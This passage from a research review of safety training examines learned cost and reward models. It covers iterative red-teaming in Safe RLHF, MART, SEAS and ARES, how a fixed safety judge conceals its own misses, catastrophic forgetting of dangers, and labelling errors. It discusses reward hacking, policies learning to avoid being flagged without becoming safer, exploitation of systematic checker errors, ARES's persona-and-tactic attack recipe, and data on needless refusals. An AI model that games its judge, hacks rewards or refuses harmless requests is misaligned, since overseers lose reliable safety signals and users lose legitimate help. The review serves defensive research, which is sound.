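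A policy may never produce this kind of text, because it normally starts out writing fluently and most training methods penalise it for moving far from its starting point. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly argue that a reward model's errors on odd formatting are tolerable as long as the policy doesn't produce such formatting. But this protection depends on the penalty and the length of training, not on the reward model.

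### What would a version for cost models search for?

For a constrained agent, the adversary should look for unsafe behaviour that the cost model scores as safe and that earns enough reward to attract the policy. A version of Adv-RM could solve

$$\max_y\;\hat c_2(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c_1(y)\le\epsilon,\quad r(y)\ge\bar r$$

where $\hat c_1$ is the cost model under attack, $\hat c_2$ is a second cost model that stands in for the labeller, $\epsilon$ is a small number, and $\bar r$ is the current policy's average reward.

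The stand-in would have to measure danger rather than poor quality. Repeated prompts, missing punctuation and most gibberish are bad but harmless responses, so a cost model should score them as safe. Developers who labelled them "unsafe" would create false positives. The ranking rules of Tamber and colleagues would also need to change so that a dangerous response keeps a high predicted cost after an irrelevant sentence is added. For a robot with a camera, developers could change the colour of the walls in an image of an imminent collision, since the collision would be just as dangerous. The search would also have to stay within states that the robot can reach.

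There seems to be no published method that does this for the learned cost model of a constrained agent, although one may exist. Chirra and colleagues rely on the policy's own trajectories to expose the cost model's errors. Related work uses adversaries for other purposes:

- *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an adversary that disturbs how the environment responds to the agent's actions.
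- *TCRL* (2026) trains a constrained policy against an adversary that distorts its observations, and estimates the highest cost that could result.
- *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for situations in which the agent breaks a written specification, then adds them to its training.

These adversaries look for weaknesses in the policy. If a learned cost model scored a collision as safe, making the policy more robust to disturbances wouldn't correct the score. ReQueST comes closer to finding a model's errors by searching for overrated trajectories, but it relies on a person to label them.

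A cost-model version could also have a person check the examples that the adversary chooses. Pathmanathan and Huang say that developers could collect human preferences on the errors that REFORM finds. At 30 seconds each, checking the roughly 1,000 pairs that Adv-RM adds in a round would take about eight hours. This would catch wrong automatic labels, but the person would still see only the errors that the stand-in had revealed.

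## What do repeated rounds of red-teaming and retraining achieve in language models?

Developers of language models often attack the current policy, train on the harmful responses they find, and then attack the new policy. The reported rate of harmful responses usually falls steeply over a few such rounds. This doesn't show that retraining a cost model works, because a round can renew any of four things:

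- **The prompts.** New requests draw out kinds of response that nobody has labelled yet.
- **The policy.** It trains for longer, on more safety data.
- **The attacker.** The person or model that writes the attacks learns what works against the current policy.
- **The judge.** This is the model whose scores decide what counts as safe during training. In constrained reinforcement learning, it is the cost model.

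Many "iterative" methods update the first three but not the judge. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) and *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) train an attacker and a policy against each other under a fixed judge. By contrast, *Safe RLHF* retrains its cost model in every round, and *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs a reward model once, before retraining the policy.

| Method | Prompts | Policy | Attacker | Model that judges safety in training |
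|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | New each round | Retrained | Human researchers | Retrained each round on human labels |
| Ge and colleagues | New each round | Retrained | Retrained | Fixed |
| Diao and colleagues | New each round | Retrained | Retrained | Fixed |
| Liang and colleagues | New | Retrained once | Changes which attacks it favours | Repaired once |

### The cost model in Safe RLHF

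*Safe RLHF* (2023) is an early example of constrained reinforcement learning with a language model. It used Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, so its absolute figures are a poor guide to current models. Its design is still useful to study because it includes a separate cost model and three complete rounds of retraining.

Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They also compared responses to the same prompt and ranked them by harmfulness. The cost model $C$ learns from both kinds of label. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

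$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary.

Suppose the model assigns an unsafe response a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. It then gives a 95% probability to the crowdworker's ranking, 88% to the "unsafe" label and 73% to the "safe" label. Costs of 5 and 2 would fit the ranking equally well, but the probability of the "safe" label would drop to 12%.

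The cost model needed the safe/unsafe labels as well as the comparisons. A model trained on the comparisons alone agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels only 55.4% of the time on a test set, whereas the first round's cost model agreed 95.62% of the time.

The policy then trains under a limit on average cost, and the method adjusts the Lagrange multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\text{average cost}-\text{limit}\big)$$

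This keeps $\lambda$ above zero and makes it change faster when it is large. The researchers first wrote the constraint for every response, but found that too hard to enforce and constrained the average cost instead. With a limit of zero, a policy could meet this constraint even if 10% of its responses had a cost of 10 and were clearly unsafe. If the other 90% had a cost of −2, the average would be −0.8.

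### What changed in each of the three rounds

Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest policy and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses the original set didn't cover. One weakness was a tendency to argue for harmful positions on request. The second policy would answer no when asked directly whether restricting education was beneficial, but it could list advantages when told to explain them. The other safety prompts came mostly from public datasets.

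In each round, the latest policy then generated several new responses to each prompt, and crowdworkers labelled them. The researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on human labels each round, but it is unclear from the paper whether they also reused labels from earlier rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that wrote the responses | Alpaca-7B | Policy from round 1 | Policy from round 2 |
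| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with at least one unsafe response | 59% | 38% | 17% |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

As the policy became safer, the cost model had fewer unsafe responses to train on. The number of pairs stayed roughly constant, but the share with an unsafe response fell by more than two-thirds.

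The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the later cost models probably had to classify more difficult cases, as obviously harmful responses had become rare. The share of safe responses also changed. About 88.5% of the responses in the third round's pairs were safe, so if the test data had the same mix, a model that labelled every response safe would have been more accurate than the cost model, which scored 85.88%. A false-negative rate for each round would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

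Each round took about three weeks of labelling and checking, then 10 to 20 hours of training. The labels cost about $70,000 in total. The cost model stayed frozen during training, and *Safe RLHF* warns that continuing to train against the same models can easily lead to reward hacking. The researchers therefore compared versions of the policy from different points in each run, using a small human evaluation and a separate set of learned scores, and kept one from before overoptimisation began.

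### Did retraining the cost model make the policy safer?

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Crowdworkers judged these responses, so the result doesn't depend on the cost model's scores. In head-to-head comparisons, people also rated the final policy 238 Elo points more harmless than Alpaca-7B and 364 points more helpful, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons respectively.

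The evaluation prompts included questions written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The red-teaming prompts targeted the first and second policies but not the third and final one, so the 2.45% measures how the final policy handles ordinary harmful requests and old attacks. New attacks designed for the final policy might have succeeded more often.

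The fall in harmful responses is large and credible, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from retraining the cost model. Between one round and the next, several things changed together:

- The prompts came to include successful attacks on the previous policy.
- The policy continued training from where the last round had ended. Its penalty for moving away from its starting point now applied to this new starting point, which let it move further from Alpaca-7B.
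- The researchers retrained both the cost model and the reward model.
- In round 2, they also tightened the cost limit from 0 to −3.

New prompts, more training or a tighter limit might each have made the policy safer even with the old cost model. Some of the improvement came in the first round, when there was no older cost model to replace.

The paper's ablations support the design of the cost model but don't test the effect of updating it. Harmlessness improved much less when the raw output of a safety classifier served as the cost, and also when a single human preference combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

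A direct test would split the second round into two branches that start from the same policy and use the same prompts, cost limit and number of training steps. One branch would keep the first cost model and the other would use the retrained one. Crowdworkers would then label the responses of both policies, including responses to new attacks on each. Tian and colleagues split a training run this way to test one revision of a scoring rubric, but they measured the quality of video scripts rather than safety.

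### MART: four rounds with a fixed judge

In *MART*, the attacker and the policy both start as versions of LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters. The method needs about 1,700 human-written attacks to begin, and then runs without people:

1. **Attack.** The attacker writes new prompts that resemble its earlier successes.
2. **Respond.** The policy answers them.
3. **Judge.** Two existing reward models from Meta's Llama 2 project score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
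4. **Retrain the attacker** on the prompts that drew out answers with low safety scores.
5. **Retrain the policy** on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

The training never updates the two reward models. The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety model classed as violations. The researchers wrote the first set of test prompts, and the second is a public set from Anthropic.

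| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' test set | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's test set | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| Attacker's latest prompts | n/a | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

Most of the gain on the fixed test sets came in the early rounds. The attacker's success rate held up for two rounds and then fell. At about 10%, it produced too few useful examples for another round, so the researchers stopped. They suggest that further progress would need other attack methods or human attackers.

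*MART*'s main result is an 84.7% reduction in violations, measured by the same safety model that chose the training data. Human raters found a 53.7% reduction on the same prompts. The next table compares the violation rates measured by the model and by people.

| Policy | Researchers' set: people | Researchers' set: model | Anthropic's set: people | Anthropic's set: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 26.7% |
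| After four rounds | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Before training, the safety model flagged almost twice as many answers on the researchers' set as people did. After four rounds, it flagged fewer than people did. This would be expected if the policy had learned to avoid being flagged without becoming equally safe. However, the safety model also flagged fewer answers than people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were not part of this training, so it may simply be poor at detecting the subtler violations that remain once a policy is mostly safe. On Anthropic's set, it still flagged more answers than people did after four rounds.

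Either explanation is a reason to update the safety model, which the policy was still learning from. The safety model had been strict enough for the original policy but had become too lenient for the new one on the researchers' prompts.

### SEAS: the attacker catches up

Diao and colleagues use a similar loop with smaller models. The attacker and the policy start from Llama 3 8B, without its usual safety training. In each round, the attacker writes 25,000 prompts and the policy answers each one five times. Llama Guard 2, a published safety classifier, labels all 125,000 answers. The attacker learns to prefer prompts that succeeded over prompts that failed, and the policy learns to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same prompt. The loop does not update Llama Guard 2.

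After three rounds, the success rate of attacks in a fixed test set had fallen from 62.20% to 7.00%. The researchers also ran every version of the attacker against every version of the policy:

| Attacker | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.89% | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| After round 1 | 88.21% | 59.02% | 14.55% | 7.08% |
| After round 2 | 91.28% | 90.55% | 51.47% | 24.92% |
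| After round 3 | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | 73.97% |

The original attacker's success rate of 3.12% against the final policy overstates how well that policy is protected, because the final attacker succeeds 73.97% of the time. That is more often than the original attacker succeeded against a policy with no safety training.

In each round, training the policy on an attacker's successes reduced that attacker's success rate by half to three-quarters, and training the attacker again brought the rate back to at least 50%. The first two rounds of policy training gave almost no protection against the final attacker, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time after each of them.

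The attacker had also become much stronger, so the policy wasn't getting worse. It had learned to resist the attacks in its training data, but a better attacker could still find many others that worked. The success rate on a fixed test set can't show this, because the attacks in the set stay the same while the attacker improves.

Part of the 73.97% could also come from mistakes by the judge, Llama Guard 2. The attacker is rewarded whenever the judge labels an answer unsafe, so it may learn to write prompts that make harmless answers look dangerous. People would need to check a sample of the attacks to see how often this happens.

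### How a fixed judge protects its own mistakes

A false negative is a more serious problem. If an attacker elicits a harmful answer that the fixed judge scores as safe, both *MART* and *SEAS* count the attack as a failure. The attacker then isn't trained to write similar prompts, and *SEAS* may train it to avoid them. The harmful answer can also enter the policy's training data as an example of good behaviour.

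The loop therefore steers its search away from harmful text that the judge misses, while training the policy to produce it. More rounds can't correct this, and the measured violation rate will keep falling as long as the same judge measures it. Finding the judge's errors requires another source of labels, such as people, a different model, or text known to be harmful because the attacker wrote it to be.

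### ARES: finding prompts that defeat both models

Liang and colleagues at Amazon use the last two of these sources. Their system, ARES, looks for cases in which a policy gives a harmful answer and its reward model scores that answer highly. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was a published Skywork model with 4 billion parameters. ARES has no separate cost model, so a harmful answer that the reward model overrates corresponds to a danger that a cost model misses.

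The attacker, called the Safety Mentor, is an 8-billion-parameter language model whose developers have removed its tendency to refuse. It builds each attack prompt from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for a realistic fake video to show a jury. The Safety Mentor also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer to each prompt.

ARES then runs two checks. The policy answers the prompt, and a language model acting as judge rates the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (extremely harmful). Separately, the reward model scores the Safety Mentor's two answers. The results determine what needs repair:

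| What fails | Policy gives a harmful answer | Reward model approves of harm | ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | No | Yes | Reward model |
| Policy only | Yes | No | Policy |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Both |

If only the policy fails, ordinary reinforcement learning should help, because the reward model already gives the harmful answer a low score. If the reward model fails too, further training would reinforce the harmful answer. If only the reward model fails, nothing harmful happens yet, but a later policy could exploit the error. Finding the error now makes it possible to fix it before then, which a loop based only on the policy's own answers can't do.

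After 500 rounds of random combinations, ARES starts to favour ingredients that have worked. An ingredient with weight $w$ gets the new weight

$$w'=\min\!\Big(w\big(1+0.2\,\tfrac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5}+0.2\,\min(\tfrac{s_{\text{RM}}}{40},1)\big),\;0.15\Big)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm rating and $s_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. If an attack gets the worst harm rating and a reward of 40, a weight of 0.05 rises to 0.07. If the reward is 0, it rises only to 0.06. The search therefore moves towards attacks that defeat both models, and the cap of 0.15 stops any one ingredient from taking over. ARES also raises the weight of the ingredient's whole category, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

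ARES first retrains the reward model on harmful answers that it had scored too highly, then uses the repaired model to train the policy on the prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset that discourages needless refusals. The search took nine hours, retraining the reward model two and a half, and retraining the policy one and a half.

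The researchers compared ARES, which used 4,000 examples from its own search, with the same two-stage repair using 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe answers | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, safe answers | 74% | 82% | 96% |
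| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 48% | 61% | 56% |

The judge counts an answer as safe only if it refuses completely, so a policy that refused everything would score 100% on the first three tests. Such a policy would do badly on XSTest, which measures needless refusals. ARES raised needless refusals by three percentage points, and the FalseReject data limited this increase. Without that data, the policy refused 19% of harmless requests and gave safe answers to 99% of the StrongReject prompts. Leaving out the general helpfulness data raised needless refusals to 14% and lowered the MMLU score to 51%.

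### How much did repairing the reward model add?

Liang and colleagues argue that training the policy with an unrepaired reward model would preserve the weaknesses both models share. They also report a version that repaired only the policy, which partly tests this claim.

| Version | Examples from the search | StrongReject | HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy repaired, original reward model | 3,000 | 94% | 86% | 9% |
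| Both repaired | 4,000 | 97% | 95% | 10% |

If both versions started from the same policy, training with the original, unrepaired reward model produced most of the gain on StrongReject and about half of the gain on HarmBench.

The full repair did better than the policy-only version, but it also had a third more examples. The extra examples don't seem to explain the whole difference, because with only 2,000 examples the full repair reached 91% on HarmBench, five points more than the policy-only version reached with 3,000. This suggests that updating the learned model helps, although a comparison with equal data and several training runs would be more convincing.

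ARES's search method mattered about as much. When ARES combined ingredients at random throughout, the full repair reached only 91% on StrongReject and 88% on HarmBench, close to the policy-only results.

The reward model also improved. Its accuracy on a set of difficult harmful requests in the RewardBench test rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, though its accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. In a cost model, the same changes would mean far fewer missed dangers and slightly more false positives.

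### A second search after the repair

After the repair, the share of the researchers' attacks that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They didn't retrain on the new failures because they thought most of the remaining cases were ambiguous and that removing them would make the policy refuse too much. The FalseReject ablation shows that such a trade-off exists, but it doesn't show what a second repair would have done.

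Diao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the 4.3%. Their original attacker also had a very low success rate against the final policy, but a retrained attacker succeeded in most of its attempts. The Safety Mentor is never trained and only changes how often it uses each ingredient from a fixed list, so a stronger attacker might find many more weaknesses. The list also covers only single messages, and ARES isn't designed to stop attacks that append strings of meaningless characters. *MTSA* (2025) applies multi-round red-teaming to longer conversations, where a harmful request can emerge over several turns.

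ARES still depends on a judge that it never updates. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. But those verdicts were on answers from the first search, before the repair, so the judge's accuracy on the repaired policy's answers, which produced the 4.3%, remains untested.

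## Does a retrained model forget dangers that the policy no longer meets?

A neural network can lose what it has learned when its training data change, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A retrained cost model is at risk of this because a safer policy produces fewer dangers to label, as happened over the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*. If the old examples also drop out of the training data, the cost model may start to give safe scores to dangers it once recognised, and the policy could return to them.

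The clearest account of this cycle concerns an agent's estimates of future reward, not a separate cost model. The evidence on cost and reward models is more limited, but it suggests that they can forget when developers train them only on new data, and that keeping the old data largely prevents this.

### The forgetting cycle

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the cycle in deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN estimates the total future reward of each action in a given state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The cycle has four stages:

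1. **Learn.** The agent causes a catastrophe, and the network learns low values for the actions that led to it.
2. **Avoid.** The agent stops taking those actions, so its new experience contains no examples of the catastrophe.
3. **Forget.** Training on the new experience changes the network, and nothing in the data keeps the old estimates low.
4. **Return.** The estimates drift upwards until the agent takes the dangerous actions again.

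Increasing the penalty for the catastrophe doesn't break the cycle, because the penalty disappears from the training data when the examples do. The problem arises because a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so updating its value for one state can change its values for others. An agent that stored each state's value separately in a table wouldn't have this problem.

Storing all past experience helps less as the agent accumulates safe steps, because danger states become a smaller share of the data. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps while learning a task, 200 of them in danger states, and then behaves safely for another million. Danger states make up 200 of the 1,010,000 stored states, or 0.02%. The table shows how many of them would appear in a batch of 64 training examples.

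| How the batch is chosen | Danger states in the batch |
|---|---|
| At random from all stored states | One in about every 79 batches |
| At random from the latest million states | None |
| Half from danger states, half from safe ones | 32 |

The second row describes a first-in-first-out replay buffer, which discards the oldest experience when it is full. With unlimited storage, the danger states are never discarded but keep getting rarer. After ten million safe steps, one would turn up about once every 780 batches.

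### How intrinsic fear works

Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is close. It is a kind of cost model, but it needs no human labeller as long as the environment signals each catastrophe when it happens. Training works as follows:

1. **Sort past states.** After a catastrophe, the states from the last few steps before it go into a danger buffer. The number of steps is called the fear radius. Earlier states from the same attempt go into a safe buffer.
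2. **Train the fear model.** After every step the agent takes, the fear model trains on a batch with equal numbers of danger states, labelled 1, and safe states, labelled 0.
3. **Penalise the agent.** The method subtracts the fear model's output from the value that the DQN learns to predict.

The DQN's new learning target is

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the DQN's estimate of future reward and $F$ is the fear model's predicted probability of danger. The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero early in training. The penalty has the same form as in the Lagrangian, but there is no cost limit, and $\lambda$ doesn't respond to how often catastrophes occur.

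Catastrophes are rare enough for the method to keep every danger state, so a long period of safe behaviour can't displace them. But the half-and-half rule might repeat these states so often that the network memorises them instead of learning what they have in common. In the example above, each of the 200 danger states would come up about once every six batches.

The rule also inflates the predicted probabilities. A state that looks equally typical of both buffers gets a score of 50%, although its real chance of being dangerous in this example is only 0.02%. A score of 99% would mean a real chance of about 2%. This matters little if the score is only used to steer the agent away from danger, but a constrained method that compares average predicted cost with a limit would have to correct the scores first.

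### What the penalty can cost in reward

The penalty could make the agent avoid useful states that happen to be near danger. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for a perfectly accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\tilde\pi)\le\lambda\varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is a policy's average true reward per step, $\pi^*$ is the best policy without the penalty, $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy with it, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of time $\pi^*$ spends in danger states. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the penalty lowers the average true reward by at most 0.005 per step. If $\lambda$ is 40, a value used in one of the experiments, the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 2.5%, because it then equals the highest possible reward.

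A second proof covers a fear model learned from a finite number of examples. The loss due to its errors shrinks as the number of examples grows, but this assumes that the examples come from the policy that will use the model. In practice, the policy changes after each update. The paper's appendix therefore adds another term to the bound:

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\int\big|\rho_{t+1}(s)-\rho_t(s)\big|\,ds$$

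$\rho_t(s)$ describes how often the best policy under version $t$ of the fear model visits state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count in planning. The integral measures how much the distribution of visited states changes between updates, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete change. In the three-region example, where the policy moved almost entirely from A to C, the equivalent sum is 1.998.

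Smaller policy changes between updates can reduce this term, but more labels from the old policy can't. The proof also assumes that the training examples reflect how often the policy visits each state, whereas the algorithm trains the fear model on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states.

### What the experiments found

Lipton and colleagues compared ordinary DQNs with DQNs that had a fear model. They designed the first task, Adventure Seeker, to provoke forgetting. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it began to move right every time and fell off again.

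| Task | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with the fear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 steps | No more falls after at most 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping a balanced pole or leaving the screen | 20 steps | Much better than the DQN, which kept failing at a constant rate |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 steps | Higher reward, but a similar rate of deaths |
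| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 steps | Higher reward and fewer deaths |
| Freeway | Losing a life | 5 steps | Learned to score, which the DQN never did in the time allowed |

The two simple tasks provide the best evidence for the account of forgetting, because the DQN kept causing catastrophes throughout training. Freeway provides little evidence about forgetting, since the DQN had learned nothing it could forget. The penalty probably helped there by giving the agent feedback before it first scored.

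In Seaquest, deaths didn't fall with the fear model in place. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. With a fear factor fixed at 0.5, that trade can be worthwhile. A Lagrange multiplier would keep increasing the penalty while deaths exceeded the limit, provided that the fear model detected the danger.

As a simpler remedy, Lipton and colleagues also trained the original DQN more often on its past catastrophes. They report no improvement over the ordinary DQN but give no figures. They conclude that the agent needs a danger zone, meaning a warning some steps ahead of the catastrophe.

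The Cart-Pole results support this explanation. With a fear radius of 5, some runs survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In those that failed often, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. Intrinsic fear therefore combines a lasting memory of danger with an early warning and an extra penalty, and the experiments don't show how much the balanced buffers contribute by themselves.

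### Splitting the agent's whole replay buffer

Xu and colleagues apply a similar rule to training the agent itself, which uses a world model to look several steps ahead before it acts. They divide the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and draw equally from both, so a batch of 512 contains 256 unsafe examples. These batches train the policy, its value estimates and the world model. The Blockers, which judge whether an action is dangerous, have already finished training.

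Equal sampling overstates how common danger is, so Xu and colleagues correct for it with importance sampling, which weights each example by its true share of the data divided by its share of the batch. In the example with 200 danger states, a full correction would give each danger state a weight of about 0.0004 and each safe state about 2. Danger states would then appear in every batch but have no more total influence than under random sampling. The main benefit would be steadier training, because the network would no longer train for dozens of batches without any danger states.

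Xu and colleagues tested an agent with neither Blockers nor a split buffer, and it kept causing catastrophes even after its performance had levelled off. An agent that had both but didn't look ahead caused far fewer, which they credit to the split buffer. However, the Blockers also stopped some of that agent's dangerous actions, and no experiment changes the buffer alone.

### Does a separate danger model forget too?

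Lipton and colleagues show forgetting in the DQN's value estimates. They never train a fear model on an ordinary replay buffer, so we can only infer that a separate danger model would forget in the same way. The inference is reasonable because the fear model has almost the same architecture as the DQN and would see the same shrinking share of danger states.

But a fear model may be more stable than a DQN because it learns from fixed labels. A DQN's learning target includes its own estimate for the next state, so an error in one state's estimate can spread to others. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that forgetting in a DQN rises and falls with the gap between its estimates and these moving targets.

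*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) comes closest to testing this question directly. An agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, and its replay buffer kept all its past experience. After the last task, the policy failed the second task in all three runs, scoring 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6. But the world model's reward predictor still distinguished success from failure on that task about as well as when the agent had first learned it. The part of the model that predicts when an attempt will end also remained accurate, including on a task where lava kills the agent.

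The learned model therefore retained what the policy forgot, but only because old experience stayed in the buffer. Without that experience, new training overwrote the world model's internal representations. The agent was small, and Nijjer tested a reward predictor, not a cost model.

Two earlier results fit this pattern. Pathmanathan and Huang continued training their reward model on new examples alone, and it became hardly better than guessing. Vidgen and colleagues kept the old data when they retrained their hate-speech classifier, and it got no worse on the first round's test.

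When Chirra and colleagues kept only recent labels for their robot cost model, the apparent forgetting led to false positives, not the false negatives that would restart the cycle. The kind of error probably depends on the new data. A model retrained mostly on "unsafe" labels may forget what safe behaviour looks like, while one retrained mostly on "safe" labels from a now-safe policy may forget what danger looks like.

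### Forgetting in safety classifiers

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first of these risks. The paper describes a small classifier trained to block unsafe prompts to language models, then updated on ten kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The system detects new kinds by measuring how far a prompt lies from the original training data. Each update used about 50 jailbreak prompts, all unsafe.

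The researchers compared two ways of updating. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After the updates, both versions caught nearly all of the new attacks. On 954 ordinary prompts, the median F1 score was 80% with full fine-tuning and 85% with LoRA, and the LoRA score hardly changed during the updates.

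The fully fine-tuned classifier's 80% F1 score on ordinary prompts may reflect a more serious failure, which is that it has forgotten how to recognise safe ones. Of these prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 safe. A classifier that flagged every prompt would therefore get an F1 score of 80.3%, if F1 treats "unsafe" as the class to detect, and would also catch every attack. False-positive and false-negative rates would show whether the classifier still recognises safe prompts, but the paper gives only the combined score.

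Yang and colleagues also updated a single classifier on each of the ten attacks in turn. It caught 100% of each attack, and they conclude that it remembers earlier attacks. But they seem to have tested each attack only right after the update for it. To measure forgetting, they would need to test the final classifier on all ten attacks and on ordinary safe prompts.

Developers already run such update loops in commercial products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier from Sangfor, a technology company, that went through six rounds of updates on live traffic. Each round starts from the deployed classifier and generates about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Harmless examples on the same topic as the harmful ones stop the classifier from flagging everything on that topic.

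Ming and colleagues argue that equal numbers of examples aren't enough, because the deployed classifier tends to make most of its mistakes in one direction on a new threat. They therefore rebalance the examples around those mistakes, and they report that the classifier kept its general screening ability over the six rounds. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. A general score could also stay high even if the classifier forgot one rare kind of harm. Developers could check for this by keeping a separate test set for each danger they have repaired and running every new version on all of them.

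### When the policy forgets but the cost stays correct

A policy may forget how to avoid a danger even if the cost model still assigns the right costs. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested agents whose costs came directly from the environment, so there was no cost model that could forget. In one test, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping over a coffee mug.

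An agent trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe reinforcement learning method, tipped the mug more when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. This happened again the second time it reached the button task, which suggests forgetting, since the task was no longer new.

Safe EWC, which the same researchers had introduced in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), avoided these spikes. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. But it succeeded at the tasks only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation. Because the arm seldom completed its task, it may also have had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

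The cost penalty also seems to matter more than the protected weights. On a running task with a speed limit, an ordinary agent had a total cost of 7,368. Protecting the weights without a cost penalty reduced this to 6,423, and adding the penalty reduced it to 393.

Studies of language models disagree about how much a policy forgets during reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model trains on its own current responses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods in models that handle both images and text. Developers usually train cost models by supervised learning on stored labels, so cost models wouldn't get any protection that comes from a model training on its own responses.

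A policy that forgets to avoid a danger needs a working cost signal to correct it, even if it has behaved safely for a long time. A penalty can correct the policy only after it has started to move back towards danger, as with the unblocked Pong agents of Saunders and colleagues.

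## What happens when the labels are wrong?

Retraining a cost model brings it closer to the labeller's judgement, which may be wrong. If the cost model misses a danger and the labeller also marks it as safe, the new label reinforces the false negative, and so does every later round. Retraining can also create a false negative if the labeller marks as safe a danger that the cost model had correctly flagged. In most of the robot experiments so far, a program with access to the true cost or reward supplied the labels, so this problem couldn't arise.

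How much harm a labelling error does depends largely on whether the policy can cause it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers in language-model training, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the response, except for whether it is right or wrong. A systematic error occurs when the response has a particular feature, such as a certain word or layout. Training can teach a policy to produce that feature, so the policy can exploit systematic errors but not random ones. Training can also create new errors, because the policy may learn to behave in ways that mislead the labeller.

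### Random mistakes

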